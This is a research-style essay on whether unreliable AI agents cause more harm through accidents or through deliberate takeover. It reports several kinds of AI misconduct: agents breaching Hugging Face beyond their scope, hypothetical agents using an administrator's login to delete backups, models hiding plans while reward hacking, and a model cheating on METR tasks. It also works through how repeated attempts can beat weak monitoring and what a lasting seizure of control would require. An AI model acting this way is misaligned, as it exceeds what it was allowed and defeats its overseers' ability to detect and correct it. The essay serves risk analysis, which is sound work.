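# Accidental Harm and Deliberate Takeover as Risks from Unreliable AI Agents

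## Accidents, takeovers and the unreliable agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's servers, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts agents, which do a job on the user's behalf, with chatbots, which respond to a question or an instruction. Companies now give agents jobs that run for hours. During these jobs, agents sometimes take access, computing power or information that nobody gave them. They also still make mistakes that ruin long jobs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems do badly.

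Much of the worry about AI and catastrophe concerns deliberate takeover, in which AI systems act to gain lasting control over people or institutions. An agent that seeks more access than its operators allowed, but often loses track of long plans, would probably fail at this, because seizing and keeping control of anything large is a long project. It might still be dangerous if it abandons an attempt to gain access halfway through, breaks things it doesn't understand, or starts a cascading failure, in which one component's fault causes others to fail in turn. Safeguards against a patient adversary only partly overlap with those against a clumsy one, so it matters which deserves more of the worry.

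### Carlsmith's argument and the planning condition

The case for worrying about takeover has a careful statement from 2021. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke it into six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
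2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith's yardstick is more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
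6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so the probability that all six are true is the product of their conditional probabilities. Carlsmith put the first premise at about 65% and all six together at about 5%, then raised the estimate for all six to over 10% in May 2022. He calls the numbers rough and unstable.

Agentic planning is the property that matters most for an unreliable agent. A system has it if it uses a model of the world to make plans towards an objective, and carries them out. In Carlsmith's account, the model represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and the system picks actions whose outcomes rate well by some criterion. A system qualifies if it comes close enough to this that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it works this way, even if it doesn't literally run that procedure. Words like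 "aim" and "seek" have the same modest meaning when applied to software. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request but does nothing with it. The objectives can be short-lived, and the system need not plan all the time.

Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner doesn't require its plans to work. AlphaGo planned even in the games it lost. An agent might set out to move a database and choose sensible steps, but lose track at step forty of what it did at step twelve and corrupt the whole database. That agent plans poorly, but it still meets the definition.

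Carlsmith's argument deals with competence elsewhere. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power in today's world (such as research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion), well enough to automate those tasks almost fully. Strategic awareness means having a model of the world good enough to answer, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system had more computing power or if someone tried to switch it off. Premise 5 requires far more than either, because the power-seeking has to keep working while people try to stop it. An agent could be superhuman at short hacking tasks and still fail at this. Carlsmith partly concedes the point, saying that he set his capability threshold low enough to admit some systems that might not be all that threatening, even in aggregate.

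Premise 4 is different because it is defined by damage, and failed attempts also cause damage. If many agents tried to seize power over a few years and all failed, but destroyed a trillion dollars' worth of systems in the process, premise 4 would be true and premise 5 false. Much of the harm to expect from unreliable power-seeking is of this kind, and Carlsmith has no reason to estimate it separately because his argument continues to premise 6. A single agent's failures should still be interpreted cautiously, since premise 5 concerns power-seeking in aggregate, and Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of many interacting systems, some of which might catch the others' mistakes.

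Carlsmith passes over ordinary accidents, such as plane crashes and reactor meltdowns, because the damage they do is passive. Contamination may spread, but it does not work against the clean-up crew. Similarly, an AI system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it reached an existential scale.

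That is a good argument about existential catastrophe but a weaker one about catastrophe. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or societal breakdown, while an existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Carlsmith takes his definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, from the philosopher Toby Ord. A power-grid collapse that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Conversely, humanity could in principle lose control of its future permanently with few deaths, which is partly why the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe is a separate premise.

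Both parts of Carlsmith's reasoning are weaker when applied to catastrophe in the broader sense. People keep raising the limit set by "the power it already has". Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that determine how bad a loss of control could get: how critical the affected systems are, what access the AI has, and what it has permission to do. An agent that runs part of an electricity grid already has a great deal of power and doesn't need to seek more. Containment also takes time, and an agent that doesn't resist it can still do a lot of harm in the meantime.

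### How a dull task produces a grab for access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first gave a reason to expect an agent to seek power even when its task has nothing to do with power. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) summarises his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent will act to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources, so long as these make it more likely to reach its final goal. Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion from his definition of power, which is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Access, computing power, money and not being shut down all fit that definition. A power-adjacent subgoal is an intermediate aim of gaining or keeping something of this kind.

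Suppose a retailer asks an agent for a sales forecast by Friday. The calculation would take thirty hours on the agent's machine, but the deadline is twenty hours away. The agent could simplify the calculation, ask for an extension, or use another department's idle machines with a login it has come across. If it picks whichever action best produces an accurate forecast by Friday, it will use the other department's machines unless its criterion also counts against unauthorised access. It would likewise treat a shutdown that the IT department had scheduled for Thursday night as an obstacle to the forecast.

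Two things limit what this example proves. First, the subgoal ends with the task, because the agent has no use for the extra machines once the forecast is done. Second, the thesis is about what would help an agent. Whether a particular agent works out that more access would help, and whether its training disposes it to act on that, are empirical questions.

Training may also cause boundary-crossing more directly. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI companies encourage cheating and concealment by optimising their models against narrow measures such as task-completion rates, user approval and benchmark scores. Getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not want is called reward hacking. Acemoglu thinks this kind of distorted training caused the recent security breaches, and he sees no compelling evidence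 that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. He may underestimate how hard the better training is. But his argument weakens the common inference that an agent that broke out was seeking power, since it may have been seeking only a high score.

### Three questions for sorting cases

The same act can have very different causes, so it helps to ask of any incident whether the harm served the agent's aim, whether the agent knew it was crossing a boundary, and whether it sought lasting control. For software, "knew" can simply mean that information about the boundary was available to the agent and that its recorded reasoning or actions took account of it.

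| | Harm served the aim? | Knew of the boundary? | Sought lasting control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No | No |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | Often | Yes | No |
| Deliberate takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that a software firm asks an agent to cut its storage bill by a third, and the agent deletes the firm's backups.

In one version, the agent is trying to lower a storage bill. It finds a large folder whose name suggests old duplicates, checks a few files and deletes the folder, which held the only backups. Lowering the bill served the agent's aim, but losing the backups did not, since deleting real duplicates would have saved just as much. There is no sign in the agent's records that it had recognised the files or seen a rule that covered them. This is an accident, meaning harm that serves no aim of the agent and that the agent did not foresee or intend.

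Now suppose the agent recognises the backups and reads the firm's policy that only an administrator may delete them. It finds no other way to reach the target, so it uses an administrator's login, deletes them, reports success and stops. This is reckless pursuit of a task, in which an agent knowingly crosses a boundary to finish an assigned job without seeking lasting control.

In the last version, the agent has been granting itself permanent administrator rights. It deletes the backups because engineers could use them to restore the systems to a point before it had those rights, and it uses the storage bill as a pretext. The agent is attempting a takeover, though only of one firm.

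An AI agent might delete a firm's files by accident or as part of an attempted takeover. The firm loses the same files either way, and on the first morning its engineers may be unable to tell which has happened. Unreliability makes the distinction harder to draw. An agent attempting a takeover might overlook a second set of copies in another data centre, allowing the engineers to restore everything within hours. Or it might corrupt the live database while trying to lock them out, bankrupting the firm without anyone gaining control. Both are attempted takeovers, but the first is a nuisance and the second does the same damage as a very bad accident. Any comparison of the risks from accidents and takeovers therefore has to specify whether it classifies incidents by motive or by damage, because the two methods give different results when agents are clumsy.

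Some cases do not fit any row of the table. Suppose that an agent knows that some files are backups, finds no rule against deleting them, and deletes them because they take up the most space. This is not an accident, because the agent foresaw the harm and the harm served its aim. But the agent crossed no boundary, because nobody had set one. Bengio and colleagues would call this goal misspecification, in which the goal that people gave the system is an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind. Such cases are better kept separate than forced into a row. If an agent instead knowingly crosses a boundary and then causes harm that it had not foreseen, the case belongs under recklessness, because that category depends on the crossing.

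The second question is easier to answer for real agents than it sounds, because they write down much of their reasoning. According to a log quoted by The Korea Times, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it. Such a note is strong evidence that an agent knew it was exceeding its scope, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it didn't know, since Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models learned to obscure their plans while reward hacking.

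The third question is the hardest. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that the same attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, and that the main things missing were the treatment of humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over fully. Christiano co-invented a standard method for training language models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He is among the people most alarmed by the attack, so his agreement that it lacked the aim of lasting control carries some weight. The best available evidence on this point is probably what an agent does with its access after its task ends. Giving up the access or forgetting about it suggests that obtaining it was a subgoal, while hiding and maintaining it suggests a worse aim, such as lasting control.

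Unreliability affects the three versions of the backup story to different degrees. The usual measure of how long a task an agent can manage is its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours finishes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person a working day. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it can reach that success rate only on easier tasks. Horizons have been lengthening fast. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents reliably completed some half-hour programming tasks, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year before.

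A time horizon measures success at long tasks, but deleting a folder takes seconds, so an agent with a very short horizon can still delete one by accident, and probably through recklessness too. Locking a firm's engineers out of their own systems for a year is a long task, and people would be working against it throughout. Short horizons therefore protect mainly against this kind of deliberate takeover. Even that protection is incomplete, because a rogue deployment (a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission) could fail many times and try again. It is also uncertain whether people would notice these failures, and so whether they would serve as warning shots, meaning visible, limited failures that alert people to a larger danger.

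### What official bodies mean by loss of control

Governments and international bodies mostly use a different phrase, "loss of control", which does not match any one of the three categories.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, in the same chapter as ordinary reliability problems, and explain how it could arise from a system's capabilities, propensities and deployment environment. A major factor is misalignment, where a model acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, which can lead a system to conceal what it does or resist shutdown. Misalignment can come from misspecified goals or from goal misgeneralisation, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay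 in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control can therefore develop from a goal that nobody chose, without any initial plan to take over. In February the authors judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

By September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had established the year before, had published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the brief's definition of loss of control: a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition doesn't mention the system's aims, so it doesn't require intent. A fleet of trading agents that all malfunctioned at once, faster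 than anyone could shut them down, would meet it for as long as the malfunction lasted.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examines a narrower set of causes than its definition of loss of control covers. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, names three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. The panel's page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes capable agents with conflicting goals as "one possible route", which allows for others. It offers no estimate of how likely or how near a severe loss of control is.

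Extracts in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* show why the panel concentrates on that route. Greater competence makes a system safer if it errs from ignorance or at random, but not if its actions consistently work together towards the wrong goal, in which case better planning can make it more dangerous. The panel treats the Hugging Face attack as a case of the second kind. The distinction is sound, but a real agent can pursue a bad goal consistently and still make random errors along the way. Researchers have begun to measure this mixture using error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between runs rather than from a consistent mistake.

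Other uses of "loss of control" also leave out intent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades cases by how far the control mechanisms have failed, up to a fifth level where corrective measures no longer work, and expects the problem to emerge gradually. The press uses the phrase even more loosely. The Hindustan Times applies it to any case where a system acts outside its rules, goals or oversight and becomes hard to stop, steer or reverse, including slow drift in performance while human monitoring weakens. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that significant loss-of-control events are already happening.

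An accident can be a loss of control under any of these definitions if the people who should have stopped it can't do so in time. An attempted takeover that engineers reliably shut down within minutes is not a loss of control under the UN panel's definition.

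## How errors add up in long plans and in many small tasks

A long plan fails if any essential step goes wrong, while one bad action is enough to cause an accident. Elementary probability makes this contrast precise and shows how easily it weakens.

### Two formulas

Suppose a plan has n steps, each of which depends on the ones before it, and an agent gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a plan of 500 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds about 0.7% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right succeeds 61% of the time.

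Now suppose that agents do N separate tasks, each with a probability q of an action harmful enough to count as an accident. The chance that they finish every task without an accident is (1 − q)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is one in a million and there are a million tasks, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. The average number of accidents is one, but sometimes two or three happen and sometimes none.

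Which formula applies depends on whether the parts of the work depend on each other. METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI agents, makes a similar distinction. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the work. An agent that gets one problem wrong still has 999 answers. Debugging a complex system is different, because each fix exposes new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

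Making agents more reliable changes the two probabilities at different rates. If errors of every kind become ten times rarer, the 500-step plan becomes about 92 times more likely to succeed, while the chance of an accident falls from 63% to about 10%. The next tenfold improvement helps the plan much less, raising its chance of success from 61% to 95%. A plan of any given length goes from hopeless to likely within a fairly narrow range of reliability. Nobody knows how many steps a takeover would need, or how often an agent's routine work would produce a catastrophe, so these numbers only illustrate the formulas.

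### Repairs and repeated attempts

The first formula assumes that any error ruins the plan, but agents can test their work and go back to fix mistakes. If an agent with 99% reliability per step catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. The 500-step plan's chance of success is then back to 61%.

An agent can't always repair its errors when other people are watching. It can fix a program that crashes, but it can't easily undo alerting a security team. Repair also reduces accidents only where the harm is reversible. An agent that deletes a folder and notices at once can restore it if a separate backup exists.

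An agent whose plan fails might also try again. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds and d the chance that people detect a failed attempt, and suppose that one detection ends the whole campaign. Each attempt then succeeds (probability s), fails and gets caught (probability (1 − s)d), or fails unnoticed and leads to another attempt. Unnoticed failures only postpone the result, so the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

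s / (s + (1 − s)d).

Poor monitoring can make a very bad planner dangerous. For the 500-step plan at 99% reliability, s is 0.66%. If people detect half of the failures, the agent eventually succeeds about 1.3% of the time, little better than its chance with a single attempt. If they detect only one failure in a hundred, it succeeds 40% of the time.

The 40% figure assumes no limit on the number of attempts. The campaign would last about 60 attempts on average, and a limit of ten would reduce the chance of success to about 6%. The formula also leaves out damage from failed attempts. Each one is another opportunity for an accident, so a long run of unnoticed failures should be counted in the second formula as well as the first.

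### When errors cluster

All of these results assume that errors are independent, but agents' errors clearly are not. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeds every time on about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs at a task have the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

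An agent completes more long plans when its errors are clustered in some of them than when they are spread evenly across all of them. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its 500-step plans, because they lie within its competence, and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes about 50% of the plans, compared with 0.7% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could carry out a particular long plan.

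For accidents, clustering makes bad periods rarer but worse. Suppose a new model has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it take a harmful action once in 100,000 tasks, and that it never takes one without the flaw. Over a million tasks, the average number of accidents is one, the same as if accidents happened independently at a rate of one in a million. But the chance of having any accidents is 10%, compared with 63% if they were independent, and when they do happen, there are about ten of them. If thousands of companies run the same model, those ten could also happen at once, which matters for any catastrophe that requires several failures at the same time.

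Clustered failures can make repeated attempts less or more likely to succeed, depending on whether the agent's failures or the monitoring failures cluster. If an agent fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, trying again won't help. But suppose people detect half of all failed attempts because half of the companies catch every one and the other half catch none. In the second group, an agent could keep trying until it succeeded, so its overall chance of success would be about 50%, compared with 1.3% if every company caught half.

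### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the first formula to real agents by reanalysing METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research. As tasks get longer, agents' success rates fall roughly as they would if an agent had a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. This simple curve fitted the data about as well as the one METR had used.

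An agent with a constant failure rate has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. This is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, also called its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By the earlier formula, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a half-life of about 69 steps.

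The model also implies that the horizon for any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 0.15, and the 99% horizon 0.0145. An agent that finishes half of its 16-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. Most failures at 14-minute tasks are harmless, but an agent that fails at 1% of them will fail many times a day if a company gives it thousands of them daily.

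Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord acknowledged that the difference might come from averaging over people of different ability.

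In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate after a reanalysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. On this curve, the chance of success at a task of length t is one half to the power (t/T)ᵏ, where T is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

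For a given 50% horizon, this revision makes both dangers look worse, because it implies that agents do better at very long tasks than a constant rate would predict, and worse at short ones. The estimates for short tasks are especially uncertain. Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data aren't enough to show which is right.

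Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to decline over time even when it is constant within every task, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It will complete about 45% of all four-hour tasks and 25% of all 16-hour ones, whereas a single constant rate that fitted the first figure would give only 4% for the second. The rate appears to decline because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so those it is still working on later are mostly easy. The curve therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a particular task.

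Running the same task several times gives some information that a single run per task can't. Zhao finds that, for five leading models in METR's older data, the pattern of repeated successes points to a failure rate that *rises* during a task, although this depends on assumptions the data can't verify. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR estimated the human times. Human time may also be a loose measure of difficulty. The curves alone therefore don't establish whether agents recover from mistakes in long tasks.

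### What METR's measurements can support

To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, runs each agent six times on each task, and fits a curve to the agent's successes. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (Blockchain.News) puts the model's 80% horizon at over three hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts it at four.

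A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon at least five hours. GPT-5 also fell short of the constant-rate prediction. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), so the 80% horizon was 0.18 times the 50% horizon, compared with 0.32 in Ord's original model. Anyone who judges these agents by their 50% horizons will therefore overestimate how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

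Applying these measurements to a takeover requires extrapolating much further. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. The table shows its chance of completing much longer tasks under three curves. The constant-rate curve matches only the 50% horizon, while the other two match both.

| Curve | A month's work (160 hours) | A year's work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
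| Constant failure rate | 0.1% | Effectively zero |
| Weibull | 4% | About 1 in 80 million |
| METR's type of curve | 13% | About 2% |

These curves are close together in the range that METR can measure but differ greatly outside it. Arguments that takeover is impossible for now because errors compound over a year of work, or that the risk is 2%, both depend on the shape of a curve that nobody has tested at that length. METR's tasks also don't include anyone trying to stop the agent.

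The values are rough even inside the measured range. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, uses Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, as an example. It solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few tasks that could show the upper limit of its ability. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The times humans take on the tasks are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

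Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and found that its horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with that setup. Counting such runs as failures makes sense for measuring programming skill, but it probably understates an agent's ability to get round obstacles that people have put in its way.

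METR has since changed what it measures. For its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five difficult tasks related to AI research. Its newest general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that take people far longer. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. A long plan to gain power would presumably involve many decisions that no automatic check can score, so progress on programming tasks may overstate progress towards carrying out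 such a plan.

Everyday work also seems to be much harder for agents than METR's original tasks. Using figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than experts who know it. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI.

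Short horizons on messy work also raise the risk of accidents, because agents make more mistakes where companies are using them.

### Share and level

Accidents can become a larger share of the total risk without becoming more likely. Suppose that over some period the risk of a catastrophic takeover is 2%, the risk of a catastrophic accident is 1%, and the two never happen together. The total risk is then 3%, and accidents make up 33% of it. If agents turn out to be too unreliable for most takeovers, the takeover risk might be only 0.2% while the accident risk is still 1%. Accidents would then make up 83% of a total risk of 1.2%.

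Unreliability has made the world safer in this example, although nearly all of the remaining risk is from accidents. It would have increased the total risk only if it had added more than 1.8 percentage points to the accident risk, nearly tripling it. The compounding of errors in long plans is no reason to expect such an increase. Compounding lowers the risk of takeover, but estimating how often agents cause accidents requires the second formula and an estimate of q.

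Accidents' share also depends on whether one counts all catastrophes or only existential ones. Suppose that every takeover in the example would be an existential catastrophe but only one accident in twenty would be. After the fall in takeover risk, accidents would account for 83% of all catastrophes but only 20% of existential ones. People who accept all these probabilities could therefore still disagree about which danger deserves more attention.

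Where effort should go depends on how much each risk can be reduced at a given cost, as well as on its share of the total. If a cheap safeguard would halve the remaining takeover risk and no affordable measure would reduce accidents, the safeguard could be the better use of money even when takeovers are a small part of the total.

### How reliability changes what people delegate

The example kept accident risk at 1% while agents' reliability varied. In practice, people decide how many tasks to give agents, and how much damage an agent can do in each, based partly on how reliable agents seem.

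If agents become ten times less likely to take a harmful action on each task, but companies then give them ten times as many tasks, the chance of at least one accident stays almost the same. If companies give them a hundred times as many, the chance rises. Companies can also give agents broader authority. A mistake by an agent that edits web pages may take an afternoon to fix, while the same mistake by one that controls payments could stop a company from trading.

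People may also stop checking an agent's work once the agent becomes more reliable. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 100,000 tasks and reviewers catch 90% of these actions, one gets through per million tasks. Suppose a new version is ten times more reliable and the company dismisses its reviewers. One harmful action still gets through per million tasks, but nobody is there to notice when conditions change and the rate goes up.

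A good record justifies less trust than it seems to. After 10,000 tasks without a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% upper limit), which would mean about 300 harmful actions over a million tasks. An organisation that gives an agent more authority because of such a record is relying on a level of safety it has not observed, and the failures most relevant to catastrophe are likely to be too rare to show up in a trial.

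Delegation also makes deliberate takeover easier, even if agents' reliability stays the same. Some steps in a 500-step takeover plan would go towards getting access. If an agent's job already gives it that access and the plan shrinks to 100 steps, the plan's chance of success rises from 0.7% to 37%, assuming each step succeeds 99% of the time. Legitimate access would probably also make failed attempts harder to detect, because more of what the agent did would look like ordinary work.

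Visible unreliability slows this process. The newsletter piece *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that Mythos Preview's record on METR's tasks will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Evidence from real workplaces supports that caution, which probably prevents accidents and limits what a badly motivated agent could reach. But companies learn caution mainly from frequent failures. As these become less common, caution may fade faster than the rare, serious failures do. The most dangerous period for accidents would then come when agents are fairly reliable. If people instead expand agents' responsibilities more slowly than errors decline, and keep checking the agents' work, accident risk will fall as agents improve.

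## Which catastrophes need reliable planning

Most of the catastrophes that people fear from AI combine features of two extremes, a long plan and a large batch of separate tasks. An agent's unreliability therefore protects against some catastrophes more than others.

### Four questions about a catastrophe

Four questions help to show how well an AI system would have to plan to cause a given catastrophe:

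1. How many steps depend on one another?
2. Can it retry a failed step cheaply and without anyone noticing?
3. Does an opponent react? People who are trying to stop a system change the situation while it is still carrying out its plan.
4. Must someone actively maintain the result? A burnt building stays burnt, but a regime that seized power last year can lose it this year.

The need for reliable planning can change after the trigger, the event that sets the harm in motion. An arsonist needs some skill to start a fire but none to keep it burning, while a kidnapper needs skill for as long as the kidnapping lasts.

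*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts catastrophes partly by the intent behind them and the competence of the AI. The four questions are about the task instead, because the same agent might be competent enough to crash a market but not to run a country.

| Catastrophe | Dependent steps | Retries | Opponent | Upkeep | AI reliability needed before the trigger | AI reliability needed after it |
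|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting seizure of a state or an AI company | Many | Few after discovery | Yes, throughout | Yes | High | High |
| Agents that copy and fund themselves | Some for each copy | Many | Yes, once people notice | Yes, but any copy can do it | Moderate | Low for each copy |
| Engineered pandemic | Many | Yes, while the work is secret | Mainly after release | No | High | None |
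| Self-spreading malware or an attack on infrastructure | Few to many | Yes | Yes | Only for a long outage | Low to moderate | Low, or high for a long outage |
| Military escalation | Few | Not needed | Yes, but the reaction spreads the harm | No | None | None |
| Financial cascade | Few | Not needed | No, but other traders' reactions spread the harm | No | None | None |
| Reliance on defective AI-made work | Few | Not needed | No | No | None | None, or high in a later system |

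These entries are judgements about the easiest realistic version of each catastrophe, assuming the AI gets little help. However, people can sometimes supply the reliability it lacks.

### Seizing control and keeping it

To control a state, an AI system would need the army, the police and the civil service to obey it or be unable to stop it. It would also need electricity, computers and some way of dealing with foreign governments. A failure in any of these could undo success in the others. An AI company is a smaller target, and an agent that works there may already have much of the access it needs. But the company's staff, its electricity supplier, the courts and the government could still intervene.

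An agent could look for weaknesses many times before acting openly, as long as nobody noticed. An open attempt is much harder to repeat, because people would shut down the systems involved. If the agent succeeded, it would then have to stay in control. If it had a 90% chance each year of defeating every attempt to remove it, its chance of still being in control after 20 years would be about 12%. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, it would need a 99.9% chance each year. The odds would probably improve with time, since a system that controlled a state could disarm its opponents, but it would have to survive the early years first.

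A takeover also requires many different skills. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, commenters disagreed about whether one system is likely to have them all. One expected a general-purpose AI's skills to improve together, as they mostly did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another replied that human abilities are correlated too, yet hardly anyone outperforms 99.9% of people in each of many fields. If the first commenter is right, an AI's weakest skill could quite suddenly stop being an obstacle to takeover. If the second is right, some weakness will probably remain for a long time, although human helpers might make up for it.

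How well an AI must plan also depends on how well people resist it. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov (2026) points out that most takeover stories need a brilliant AI because they assume reasonably competent defenders. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) A system only slightly better than people might succeed if politicians ordered companies to switch off safety measures, officials played down early deaths, and people openly helped it because they found it exciting or profitable.

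Kendiukhov supports this with real lapses at AI companies. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a training reward, so a model learned to write text as sexually explicit as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training run finished. Such lapses show that companies miss quiet mistakes, but they are weak evidence that a state would fail to respond to an open takeover attempt.

### Agents that copy and fund themselves

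Agents that copied and funded themselves would be a rogue deployment that no company runs. Each copy would need a computer to run on, money to pay for it and a way to make more copies. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as challenging for current systems, partly because the files are very large. An agent could avoid this by renting a model from a company, but the company could then cut it off.

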